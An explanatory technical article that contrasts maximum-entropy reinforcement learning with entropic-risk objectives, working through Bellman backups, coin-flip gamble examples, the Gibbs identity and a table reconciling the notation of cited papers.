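# Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and entropic risk: how they differ and why they are confused

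## What are the two objectives, and why are they mistaken for each other?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. In the standard version, the agent maximizes its average reward over possible outcomes. Two well-known variants also take randomness into account. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, or MaxEnt, gives the agent a bonus for spreading its choices over many actions. An entropic-risk objective makes the agent prefer either more or less predictable results, depending on the sign of one parameter. MaxEnt therefore concerns randomness in the agent's actions, while entropic risk concerns randomness in the reward it ends up with. It is easy to attribute a property of one to the other because their names and formulas are similar and researchers have credited both with robustness.

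### The basic terms

Suppose a delivery robot, the agent, has to cross a town. A *state* is the situation the agent is in (the robot is at the foot of the bridge), and an *action* is something it can do there (take the bridge, or go around by the tunnel). A *reward* is a number the agent receives after each step, here −1 for every minute on the road. The *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state, such as 70% bridge and 30% tunnel when the robot is at the bridge. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after an action, such as a 10% chance that the robot finds the bridge jammed when it takes it. The policy is part of the agent and the transition probabilities are part of the environment, and most of the confusion in this subject comes from mixing up the two. States, actions, rewards and transition probabilities together make up a *Markov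 decision process*.

The *return*, G, is the total reward in one episode, or one run from start to finish. If the bridge takes 12 minutes when clear and 40 when jammed, and it is jammed one day in ten, a robot that always uses it gets a return of −12 on clear days and −40 on jammed ones. Its *expected return*, E[G], is the average, −14.8. Many papers also multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay, but the formulas below leave it out.

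*Entropy* measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. A policy π in state s has entropy H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). This is 0.69 for an even choice between two actions, 0.33 for a 90–10 split, and zero when one action is certain. The *KL divergence* of a distribution p from a distribution q is Σ p log(p/q). It is zero when the two are equal and 0.37 when p is a 90–10 split and q is an even one.

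*Log-sum-exp* is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. For 1 and 3, it is log(e¹ + e³) ≈ 3.13, just above the larger number. Replacing the sum with an average gives 2.43, which is between the mean and the maximum. Negating both numbers and the logarithm in this averaged version gives 1.57, which is between the minimum and the mean. The signs therefore determine whether the function acts as a smooth maximum or a smooth minimum.

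### Three objectives in one notation

The MaxEnt objective, as Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, wrote it, is to maximize

E[ Σₜ ( rₜ + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and α, the *temperature*, sets how much entropy is worth in units of reward. At α = 2, an even choice between two actions earns a bonus of 1.39, which for the delivery robot is more than the cost of a minute's delay. As α shrinks to zero the bonus vanishes and the ordinary objective comes back, a limit that *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) uses to present MaxEnt as a generalization of ordinary reinforcement learning. Note that the whole expression is still a plain expectation. The entropy bonus enters as one more kind of reward, and the agent averages over good and bad luck as before.

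The second objective replaces the bonus with a penalty for departing from a fixed *reference policy* π₀:

E[ Σₜ ( rₜ − α KL(π(·|sₜ) ‖ π₀(·|sₜ)) ) ]

When developers fine-tune a language model, π₀ is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, treat MaxEnt as a special case of this KL-regularized objective, and the algebra takes one line. Suppose there are n actions and π₀ gives each of them probability 1/n. Then

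KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π log(nπ) = log n − H(π)

so subtracting α times the divergence is the same as adding α times the entropy and subtracting α log n. Over an episode of T steps the leftover term is αT log n. It is the same for every policy, and the two objectives have the same optimum. There is a catch that the phrase "up to a constant" hides. If the policy affects how long an episode lasts, or if some states offer more actions than others, the leftover term is no longer constant. MaxEnt in its usual form then gives some extra credit for long episodes and for states with many options, and the KL form with a uniform reference does not.

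The entropic-risk objective has a different shape:

−(1/θ) log E[ exp(−θG) ]

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023), a survey of the field, uses this form. The *risk parameter* θ is positive for a risk-averse agent and negative for a risk-seeking one. The expectation is over all the randomness in the return, including the policy's own. The formula comes from utility theory. It gives what economists call the *certainty equivalent* of the gamble G, the sure amount that an agent with utility u(x) = (1 − exp(−θx))/θ values exactly as much as G. When θ is positive, each further unit of reward adds less utility.

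For small θ the formula has a simple reading. Expand the exponential as 1 − θG + θ²G²/2, take the average, then take the logarithm and keep terms up to θ². What remains is −θE[G] + (θ²/2)Var(G), where Var(G) is the variance of the return, the usual measure of its spread. Dividing by −θ gives

−(1/θ) log E[ exp(−θG) ] ≈ E[G] − (θ/2) Var(G)

A risk-averse agent subtracts a penalty for spread, a risk-seeking agent adds a bonus for it, and an agent with θ = 0 considers only the mean. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz illustrate risk aversion by comparing a sure payment of 50 with a lottery that pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. Both have a mean of 50, but the lottery has a variance of 47,500. At θ = 0.0001, the approximation values the lottery at 47.6 and the exact formula at 47.7. At θ = 0.001, the approximation gives 26 and the exact formula gives 32. They differ because the exact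 formula also includes the higher moments of the return, and this lottery is skewed toward large gains. At θ = −0.001, where the agent is risk-seeking, the exact value is 82, above the lottery's mean.

The MaxEnt formula has no term of this kind. Its entropy measures the spread of actions, and anyone who knows π(·|s) can compute it without knowing the transition probabilities or the rewards. Either the spread of actions or the spread of returns can be zero when the other isn't. A robot that always takes the bridge has a policy entropy of zero, but jams give its return a variance of about 71. A robot that tosses a coin between two identical empty streets has a policy entropy of 0.69, and its return never varies.

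When random actions lead to different returns, the two objectives can change the same policy in opposite directions. In *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019) studied a one-dimensional problem where the agent explores by drawing a parameter from a bell curve. In that problem, a risk-averse update always narrowed the curve, while a risk-seeking one could widen it. They warned that risk aversion may make learning settle too early for lack of exploration. Encouraging exploration is one of the main reasons people add an entropy bonus.

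### Exponential utility, from 1972

The risk-sensitive line is the older of the two by 36 years. In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Howard and Matheson (1972) sought to maximize the "certain equivalent reward" of a decision process. They gave one procedure for processes of limited duration and another for finding the best unchanging policy when the duration is unlimited. A year later, in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, Jacobson (1973) brought the exponential objective into engineering, for linear systems with random noise and a quadratic cost. In the ordinary version of that problem, an engineer can ignore the noise when designing the best controller. Jacobson's controller depends on the size of the noise, as one would expect when the objective responds to spread. Jacobson also showed that the same controllers solve certain noise-free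 games in which a second player, either an ally or an opponent, replaces the noise.

The control theorist Peter Whittle later extended the theory to systems that the controller can observe only in part, and in the late 1980s other researchers connected it to H-infinity control, a method of designing controllers to withstand worst-case disturbances (Chapman and Smith, 2021, *Classical Risk-Averse Control for a Finite-Horizon Borel Model*). Much of entropic risk's association with robustness comes from that period.

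Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, proved that the number of samples an agent needs can grow exponentially with the size of the risk parameter θ multiplied by the effective planning horizon. Their upper and lower bounds had different exponents, a gap that Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi closed in October 2026 in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*. Both papers study a *recursive* version of entropic risk, which takes a certainty equivalent at every step instead of once for the whole return. The two versions agree without discounting, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, but with discounting they can have different optimal policies.

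### Maximum entropy, from 2008 to 2018

Work on the entropy objective began with a prediction problem. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) tried to infer what taxi drivers wanted to achieve from the routes they took, a task known as inverse reinforcement learning. Many reward functions explain the same behavior, and many distributions over routes fit the same data. They chose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit, on the principle that one should assume no more than the evidence requires. Under that choice, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

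They fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 cabs around Pittsburgh. On trips held back for testing, its predicted routes matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 75.3% for a margin-based method and 77.7% for the better version of a method that modeled each turn separately. Entropy here represented the modelers' uncertainty about the driver and was not meant to make a driver cautious. They also handled chance only roughly, assuming that random transitions have little effect on behavior to keep the formula tractable. That assumption is reasonable for a road map, where a given turn always leads to the same road.

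*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) used the idea to produce behavior instead of modeling it. Its algorithm, soft Q-learning, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the expected total of reward and later entropy bonuses after that action. These later bonuses give the agent an incentive to reach states where it will have many acceptable options. The stated motives were to help the agent explore in tasks with several good solutions and to let it reuse what it learns. For example, a simulated robot that has learned many ways of moving forward can later specialize in one.

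Soft actor-critic followed in 2018. It trains one network to act and others to estimate values, and it learns from stored experience, which made the approach practical for harder tasks such as controlling a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions. Haarnoja and colleagues summarized the aim as "to succeed at the task while acting as randomly as possible". They also repeated Ziebart's 2010 claim that maximum-entropy policies are robust to errors in the model and in estimation. By 2025 this claim was common. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) lists robustness to disturbances among the usual explanations for the success of MaxEnt methods, before describing tasks on which those methods fail. Both lines of research had thus separately gained a reputation for robustness.

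### Shared words, shared exponentials, clashing symbols

The word "entropic" in entropic risk refers to relative entropy, or KL divergence, between two distributions over outcomes, not to the entropy of a policy. The risk-averse value of a gamble is the minimum, over distorted probabilities, of its average payoff plus a KL penalty for the distortion. A reader who sees "entropy-regularized" in one paper and "entropic" in the next can't tell from the words that they involve different distributions.

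The two objectives are also confused because their formulas look alike. The optimal value of a state in soft Q-learning, its *soft value*, is α log Σ exp(Q/α), with an integral in place of the sum when actions are continuous. This resembles the entropic risk formula, −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θG)], but the soft value sums over actions, which the agent chooses, while the risk formula averages over returns, which also depend on chance. The two are still mathematically linked, and Nass and colleagues used the link to relate risk-sensitive learning to a method that limits the KL divergence between successive policies. In their correspondence, a positive temperature matches a *negative* θ, which means risk-seeking rather than caution.

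Inconsistent notation adds to the confusion. Mortensen and Talebi point out in a footnote that the field has no agreed sign for the risk parameter. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, use the same letter as Mortensen and Talebi, β, with the opposite sign, so β = 1 means risk aversion in one paper and risk seeking in the other. Brekelmans and colleagues use β for the inverse of the temperature, while papers on fine-tuning language models commonly use it for the temperature itself. More confusingly, *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), which models decision-makers with limited capacity to deliberate, uses α for the inverse temperature. The table converts between these conventions.

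| Source | Temperature α equals the source's | Risk parameter θ equals the source's | Traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haarnoja and colleagues, 2017 | α | – | γ is the discount factor |
| Haarnoja and colleagues, 2018 | α | – | after the definition, α is absorbed into the reward |
| Brekelmans and colleagues | 1/β | – | α labels a family of divergences |
| *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* | 1/α | – | α is the inverse temperature |
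| Nass and colleagues | η | γ | α is a learning rate |
| Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz | – | γ | β is the discount factor |
| Mortensen and Talebi | – | β | γ is the discount factor |
| Granados and Pacheco | – | −β | positive β is risk-seeking |
| Chapman and Smith | – | −θ/2 | the formula applies to costs, not rewards |

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) uses one parameter, β, for both KL-regularized and risk-sensitive control by design. Each random variable in a decision problem has its own value of β, whether it is an action of the agent or an observation from the environment. If all the variables are actions, the result is KL-regularized control. If β goes to infinity for every action, so that the agent simply picks the best one, but stays different from zero for the observations, the result is risk-sensitive control. The mathematics is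 the same in both cases, but β applies to different kinds of variable, a distinction that is lost if a reader remembers only that β controls both.

Even the term "certainty equivalent" can refer to different quantities. Howard and Matheson, Nass and colleagues, and Mortensen and Talebi use it for the sure amount worth as much as a random return. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* uses it for the value that summarizes any set of alternatives, and states that for planning it does not matter whether the agent makes the choice. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) applies it to the soft value, as the guaranteed utility that an agent would accept in place of its remaining decisions, after accounting for the cost of processing information. It then lists entropy regularization and robustness in economics among the settings in which researchers have studied the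 same formula. Control engineers also use the phrase "certainty equivalence principle" for the rule that noise can be ignored, which fails for Jacobson's controllers.

Work on entropic risk also borrows terms from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Granados and Pacheco call the entropic risk of future rewards "soft-value functions", although soft Q-learning had already used "soft value" for a quantity that takes a plain average over the environment's randomness.

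## How does each objective treat a gamble?

Most reinforcement learning methods find a good policy by working backward, using the values of possible next states to calculate the value of each action, and then using the action values to calculate the value of the current state. The formula for one such step is the *Bellman equation*, and applying it once is a *backup*. V(s) denotes the value of state s, and Q(s,a) the value of taking action a there. For plain expected return, Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the average of V(s′) over the possible next states s′, and V(s) is the largest Q(s,a) over the available actions. A backup therefore averages over chance outcomes and takes the maximum over the agent's choices. MaxEnt changes only the maximum, by softening it, whereas entropic risk replaces only the average.

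| | Plain expected return | MaxEnt | Entropic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over next states: Q(s,a) = | r + E[V(s′)] | r + E[V(s′)] | r − (1/θ) log E[exp(−θV(s′))] |
| Over actions: V(s) = | max Q(s,a) | α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α) | max Q(s,a) |

The MaxEnt column shows the *soft Bellman equation*, on which Haarnoja and colleagues built soft Q-learning. The entropic-risk column follows *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026). The recursive version that Mortensen and Talebi study has the same form, with a discount factor in front of the logarithm.

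The log-sum-exp over actions comes from the entropy bonus. In a single state, the MaxEnt agent chooses probabilities π(a) to maximize Σ π(a)Q(a) + αH(π). The solution is π(a) = exp((Q(a) − V)/α), where V is the soft value. Rearranging gives Q(a) − α log π(a) = V for every action. The agent takes an action with a lower Q less often, so that action gets a larger bonus, −α log π(a), which makes up the difference. With n actions, the soft value exceeds the largest Q by at most α log n, reaching that limit when all n are equally good. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, give the same bound, log 2, for a soft minimum of two alternatives.

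Entropic risk has no entropy bonus, so its maximum over actions stays hard. Sinha and colleagues begin by letting the agent randomize, which makes the value of a state the maximum over π of −(1/θ) log Σ π(a) exp(−θQ(a)). This is a kind of average of the Q values and always lies between the smallest and the largest, so no mixture of actions can beat the best single one.

Soft Q-learning starts from guesses and applies the two MaxEnt lines repeatedly. Haarnoja and colleagues proved that the guesses converge to the true soft values if those values are bounded and the agent discounts later rewards. Their simulated robots had continuous states and actions, too many to list, so they trained a neural network to estimate Q. Training reduced the squared gap between the network's estimate and the right-hand side of the equation, on transitions that the robot had experienced. They estimated the log-sum-exp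 from a sample of actions, and a second network learned to turn random noise into actions with roughly the right probabilities. Because the mean minimizes the average squared error, lucky and unlucky transitions average out in the estimate of Q.

### A sure payment and a coin flip

Suppose an agent makes one choice and then stops. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The gamble gives a reward of 3 or −1 with equal probability, so its mean reward is also 1.

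A MaxEnt agent with α = 1 first averages over the gamble's outcomes and gets Q = 1 for both actions. Its soft value is log(e¹ + e¹) = 1.693, which is the payoff of 1 plus an entropy bonus of 0.693. The agent chooses each action with probability exp(1 − 1.693) = 0.5, so it gambles half the time. A different α would change the size of the bonus but not the probabilities, because the two Q values are equal.

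An entropic-risk agent with θ = 1 averages exponentials instead. The win contributes e⁻³ = 0.05 and the loss contributes e¹ = 2.72. Their average is 1.384, so the gamble is worth −log 1.384 = −0.325. The safe action is worth 1, so the agent always takes it. With θ = −1, the exponentials are e³ = 20.09 for the win and e⁻¹ = 0.37 for the loss. The gamble is then worth 2.325, so the agent always gambles.

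The risk-averse agent would give up as much as 1.325 in reward to receive the gamble's mean for certain. It would be indifferent between the two actions only if the chance of winning rose from 50% to 88%. At those odds the gamble has a mean of 2.52, and the MaxEnt agent takes it 82% of the time. The MaxEnt agent still chooses the safe action the other 18% of the time, but not out of caution, since it would choose a sure reward of 1 just as often if the alternative were a sure reward of 2.52.

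### Widening the gamble

The example suggests that we can distinguish the two objectives by spreading the gamble's payoffs further apart, keeping their mean fixed, and checking whether the agent's behavior changes.

| Gamble pays | Mean | MaxEnt, α = 1: Q, and chance of gambling | Entropic value, θ = 1 | Entropic value, θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 1 | 1 | 1, 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 or −1 | 1 | 1, 50% | −0.325 | 2.325 |
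| 6 or −4 | 1 | 1, 50% | −3.307 | 5.307 |
| 11 or −9 | 1 | 1, 50% | −8.307 | 10.307 |

The MaxEnt agent behaves identically in every row. The risk-averse agent values a wide gamble at close to its worst payoff, and the risk-seeking agent values it at close to its best. On a longer task, this test should leave no decisions after the outcome. An agent that can see the result and adapt can benefit from extra spread even if it maximizes the plain average, because it can exploit good outcomes and limit its losses on bad ones.

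An update can look like MaxEnt and still fail this test. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) derives a policy by assuming that the agent behaved optimally and inferring which actions it probably took. When transitions are random, exact inference uses a log-sum-exp over next states as well as over actions. The backup is then Q = r + log E[exp(V(s′))], which is the entropic-risk line with θ = −1. Levine points out that a single very good outcome can dominate this backup even when terrible outcomes are likely, and calls the resulting behavior risk-seeking. In the coin-flip example, the agent would value the gamble at 2.325 and take it 79% of the time instead of 50%. Levine then changes the inference problem to restore the plain average over next states.

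### Copying the gamble

Adding a second button that triggers the same gamble does not change the possible results. But the MaxEnt agent now has three actions with Q = 1 and gives each a probability of one third, so it gambles with probability two thirds. Its soft value rises from 1.693 to log(3e) = 2.099. The risk-averse agent still takes the safe action and values the state at 1, and the risk-seeking agent still values it at 2.325, because duplicating an action does not change the maximum over actions.

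*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) uses the same structure, in which two of three actions lead to the same state, to show that spreading actions evenly need not spread outcomes evenly. Copies of an action can even outweigh a difference in average reward. If the gamble's mean reward falls to 0 while the safe action still gives a reward of 1, a MaxEnt agent with α = 1 gambles 27% of the time when it has one gamble button and 52% of the time when it has three.

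The extra options do not have to be in the same state. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) describes a choice between a direct route and a route through a junction with n exits, where all the routes give the same reward. The junction has a soft value of α log n, so the agent takes the direct route with probability 1/(n + 1), or 10% of the time when there are nine exits. The temperature α cancels out, so lowering it does not change this probability. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent had to cross a grid to its far corner and lost 1 point for every step. At a fixed temperature of 0.4, the ordinary soft Q-learning agent took an extremely long time to finish once the grid had more than six dimensions, because each dimension added two actions.

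Their remedy is to divide the temperature in each state by the logarithm of the number of actions there. This makes the largest possible bonus the same in every state, and the direct route's probability becomes one third for any number of exits. It solves only part of the problem of the copied gamble. The soft value would stay at 2 after the copy, but the agent would go from gambling half the time to two thirds of the time, because three equal Q values lead to equal probabilities at any temperature.

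Baram and colleagues use the entropy of the next state rather than the action, and split it into two parts, the environment's randomness and a part that depends on how distinguishable the actions' effects are. They keep only the second part. It counts copies of an action as one, so the agent would go back to gambling half the time. If they kept both parts, the agent would gamble two times in three even with a single gamble button, because the gamble leads to two of the three possible outcomes. A bonus with both parts responds to the environment's randomness, unlike ordinary MaxEnt, but it depends on the probabilities of the outcomes and not on their payoffs, so widening the gamble from 3 or −1 to 11 or −9 would leave it unchanged.

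With a KL penalty, the effect of adding a copy of the gamble depends on the reference policy. The optimal policy is proportional to π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/α), and the soft value is α log Σ π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/α). Suppose the reference policy gives half its probability to the safe action and half to the gamble. If it splits the gamble's half equally between the two copies, the agent still gambles half the time. If it becomes uniform over the three buttons, the agent gambles two times in three, as under MaxEnt. The soft value is 1 in both cases, even though the policy changes in the second, because every button has Q = 1 and the reference probabilities sum to one.

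### Random and deterministic policies

The optimal MaxEnt policy is random whenever there is more than one action, because exp((Q − V)/α) is never zero. Under entropic risk, a deterministic policy is enough. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) states that, for tasks of any fixed length, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the time does as well as any policy that randomizes and uses the whole history. *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (2023) extends this result to games against an opponent.

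Under the entropic objective, the agent's past gains and losses don't affect what it should do next. If it has already collected c and G′ is still to come, then E[exp(−θ(c + G′))] = exp(−θc) E[exp(−θG′)], and the factor exp(−θc) is the same for every action. By contrast, *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* notes that policies that maximize CVaR, the average return over a stated worst fraction of episodes, can need a very large memory and stop avoiding risk altogether once enough has gone wrong.

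In the coin-flip example, both risk-sensitive agents do worse by randomizing than by always taking the action they value more. Choosing between the safe action and the gamble at random, as the MaxEnt agent does, is worth only 0.13 to the agent with θ = 1, compared with 1 for the safe action. The same random policy is worth 1.87 to the agent with θ = −1, compared with 2.325 for always gambling. The 1.87 is higher than the average of the two actions' values, 1.66, because this agent is risk-seeking.

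An agent can avoid risk by spreading its bets while following a policy with zero entropy, even though spreading bets sounds like high entropy. Suppose a race between two evenly matched horses pays double the stake on the winner. An agent that always stakes 1 on each horse gets 2 for certain, and its policy entropy is zero because it always takes the same action. An agent that tosses a coin to choose a horse and stakes 2 on it gets either 4 or 0, and its policy entropy is 0.69.

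Sinha and colleagues needed both risk seeking and randomness, and had to add them separately. They train teams of agents that each see only part of the situation. In their example, two agents earn 2 if both choose their first action, 6 if both choose their second, and −10 if they fail to match. If one agent chooses its first action 90% of the time, the other gets the highest average reward by also choosing its first, so the team ends up earning 2. Under the risk-seeking objective with θ = −1, the second action is worth 3.70 to the other agent and the first 1.89, so it switches, its partner follows, and the team earns 6. But these replies are deterministic, and a team of deterministic agents can stop visiting parts of the problem that it still needs to learn about. Sinha and colleagues therefore also limited how far each update could move the policy, which kept some randomness in it.

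The determinism test has several limits:

- **Partial observation.** A robot with no memory that cannot tell two rooms apart may have to randomize, if the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. This is true even when it maximizes plain expected return.
- **Discounting.** A deterministic policy may have to change over time, because discounting shrinks later stakes and risk aversion matters less when stakes are small. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give an example with two decision rules, f and g, whose average rewards are 2 and 1.4. An agent that ignores risk always uses f. One that applies entropic risk to the discounted total uses g once and then f forever.
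- **Other kinds of risk aversion.** *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (2012) notes that a random policy can be strictly better than every deterministic one under some other risk measures. A random optimal policy therefore rules out entropic risk in a fully observed problem, unless there are ties, but it does not rule out risk aversion in general.

### Raising α and raising θ

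The table shows how the chance that each agent gambles changes as its parameter rises from zero. The safe payment is still 1, but there are two new gambles. The good one pays 4 or 0, with a mean of 2, and the bad one pays 2 or −2, with a mean of 0.

| Value of α or θ | Good gamble, MaxEnt | Good gamble, entropic risk | Bad gamble, MaxEnt | Bad gamble, entropic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
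| 0.5 | 88% | 100% | 12% | 0% |
| 1 | 73% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| 5 | 55% | 0% | 45% | 0% |

In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, raising α moves the agent toward choosing all actions equally often, regardless of their rewards. It takes the good gamble less often and the bad one more often, and at α = 5 it risks the bad gamble's loss of 2 in more than a fifth of episodes. Under entropic risk, raising θ moves the agent toward the action with the best worst case. The agent never takes the bad gamble, and it abruptly stops taking the good one at θ ≈ 0.61.

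*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan et al., 2025) proves that such jumps are the general pattern. As θ changes, the best policy switches among a finite number of deterministic policies. In problems with randomly generated rewards and transitions, each jump almost surely changes the action in just one state at one time step. A MaxEnt policy instead changes gradually with α.

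Changing the units of reward also affects the two agents in opposite ways. Suppose a programmer records the good gamble and the safe payment in dimes instead of dollars, so that every payoff is ten times larger, and leaves α and θ unchanged. The MaxEnt agent with α = 1 goes from gambling 73% of the time to gambling almost always, because the entropy bonus is now small relative to the rewards. The entropic-risk agent with θ = 0.5 goes from always gambling to never gambling, because the spread of payoffs is now large relative to its risk tolerance. Mortensen and Talebi therefore warn that a value of θ is meaningful only for a particular range of rewards.

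An agent can also use both parameters at once. *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) and *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) study objectives that contain a policy-randomness term and a separate risk parameter. *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2024) reports an experiment that tested several combinations of the two under conditions that differed from training. No combination did better than the best result from risk sensitivity alone or entropy regularization alone.

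## Why does the same formula appear in both, and when do the policies agree?

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and entropic risk share a formula because both solve the same optimization problem. Each reweights a set of probabilities toward better or worse payoffs, with a KL penalty for the change. In MaxEnt, the agent reweights the probabilities of its own actions and then acts on the new probabilities. In entropic risk, the reweighting is hypothetical and applies to chance events, which keep their true probabilities. The two approaches agree on a policy only in special cases, most of which require an environment without randomness.

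### The Gibbs identity

Let q be a probability distribution over some alternatives, let f(x) be the payoff of alternative x, and let α be a positive temperature. The *Gibbs identity*, also known as the Donsker–Varadhan formula, concerns the best trade-off between a high average payoff and a small departure from q:

max over p of { E_p[f] − α KL(p ‖ q) } = α log E_q[exp(f/α)]

The proof is short. Exponential tilting of q gives the distribution p\*(x) = q(x) exp(f(x)/α) / Z, where Z = E_q[exp(f/α)] makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for f, averaging over any distribution p and subtracting the penalty gives

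E_p[f] − α KL(p ‖ q) = α log Z − α KL(p ‖ p\*)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are equal. The best choice of p is therefore p\*, and the maximum is α log Z.

Suppose an agent can press one button for a reward of 3 or another for a reward of −1, the reference policy presses each half the time, and α = 1. Tilting gives the buttons weights of e³ = 20.09 and e⁻¹ = 0.37, so the agent presses the better one with probability 0.982. Its mean reward is 2.928 and its KL penalty is 0.603, for a total of 2.325. Always pressing the better button would raise the mean to 3 but also raise the penalty to 0.693, for a total of 2.307. Following the reference policy would incur no penalty, for a total of 1. The right-hand side of the identity gives the optimal total directly, as log((20.09 + 0.37)/2) = 2.325.

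### Who does the tilting?

If a fair coin replaces the buttons and decides between 3 and −1, we have the earlier gamble, which a risk-seeking agent with θ = −1 also values at 2.325. The arithmetic is identical, but the coin gives 3 only half the time, so the agent's average payoff is 1. The agent values the coin as if a friendly player could bias it toward 3 but incurred a penalty for doing so.

Risk aversion reverses the direction of the tilt. Applying the identity to −G, with 1/θ as the temperature, gives for positive θ

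−(1/θ) log E_q[exp(−θG)] = min over p of { E_p[G] + (1/θ) KL(p ‖ q) }

Here an imaginary adversary biases the coin to lower the agent's payoff. The KL term, which now has a plus sign, limits how far the adversary shifts the odds. At θ = 1, the adversary cuts the chance of a win to 0.018, and the mean payoff becomes −0.928. Adding the KL penalty of 0.603 gives −0.325, which is the value of the gamble under risk aversion.

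| Who tilts the odds of 3 and −1? | Tilted chance of 3 | Calculation | Value | Actual chance of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, choosing a button at α = 1 | 98.2% | 2.928 − 0.603 | 2.325 | 98.2% |
| An imaginary ally, at θ = −1 | 98.2% | 2.928 − 0.603 | 2.325 | 50% |
| An imaginary adversary, at θ = 1 | 1.8% | −0.928 + 0.603 | −0.325 | 50% |

Telling the first row from the second requires knowing whether the agent controls the variable inside the logarithm, because the value alone does not distinguish them. The adversary in the last row differs from the one that Brekelmans and colleagues attribute to policy regularization. Their adversary changes the rewards but not the probabilities of chance events.

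In *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, Ortega and Braun (2012) applied the same formula to every point in a decision tree, with a separate inverse temperature at each point. An inverse temperature of plus infinity gives the maximum, zero gives the plain average, and minus infinity gives the minimum. A backgammon player could use the maximum for their own moves, the average for the dice and the minimum for the opponent's moves. Entropic risk gives the dice a finite, nonzero inverse temperature, which treats them as a weak ally if it is positive and a weak opponent if it is negative.

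Ortega and Braun gave three interpretations of the inverse temperature: the effort spent searching for the best option, an attitude to risk, and the degree of control over a variable. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) adopts the third. There, a value near zero means the agent has no influence over the choice, while values far from zero make the choice cooperative or adversarial, depending on the sign. All three fit the formula, so an author who switches between them without saying so can make a limit on an agent's effort sound like an attitude to risk.

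The identity can also be used to estimate risk. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) applies it to the next-state term of a recursive entropic-risk equation, keeping the policy fixed and using a second distribution to model next states. When that distribution equals the true transition probabilities, the paper's approximation adds an entropy term to the reward, but this is the entropy of the environment's transitions rather than the policy entropy used in MaxEnt.

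### Separate weights for choice and chance

Bhole and colleagues combine both kinds of tilting in a single problem. The agent chooses a policy π, and an imaginary second player chooses altered transition probabilities P̃. Their paper uses costs, with one weight for the policy and another for the transitions. Converted to rewards, with α as the inverse of their policy weight and θ as the negative of their transition weight, the quantity at stake is

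E[ Σₜ ( rₜ − α log(π/π₀) + (1/θ) log(P̃/P) ) ]

Actions here follow π and next states follow P̃, so the averages of the two log-ratios are KL divergences. The agent always maximizes this quantity. The second player minimizes it when θ is positive and maximizes it when θ is negative. Applying the Gibbs identity first to the next states and then to the actions gives

Q(s,a) = r − (1/θ) log Σ P(s′|s,a) exp(−θV(s′))

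V(s) = α log Σ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α)

The best policy is proportional to π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α), and the second player's transition probabilities are proportional to P(s′|s,a) exp(−θV(s′)). The first line becomes a plain average over next states as θ goes to zero, and the second becomes a hard maximum over actions as α goes to zero. The table applies these equations to the earlier choice between a sure payment of 1 and a 50–50 gamble between 3 and −1, with a uniform reference policy.

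| Parameters | Problem | Chance of gambling | Value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| α → 0, θ → 0 | Ordinary expected return | Any (the actions tie) | 1 |
| α = 1, θ → 0 | KL-regularized, or MaxEnt up to a constant | 50% | 1 |
| α → 0, θ = 1 | Risk-averse | 0% | 1 |
| α → 0, θ = −1 | Risk-seeking | 100% | 2.33 |
| α = 1, θ = 1 | KL-regularized and risk-averse | 21% | 0.54 |
| α = 1, θ = −1 | KL-regularized and risk-seeking | 79% | 1.87 |

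In the last two rows, θ determines the value of the gamble, and α determines how strongly the difference between that value and the sure payment affects the agent's choice.

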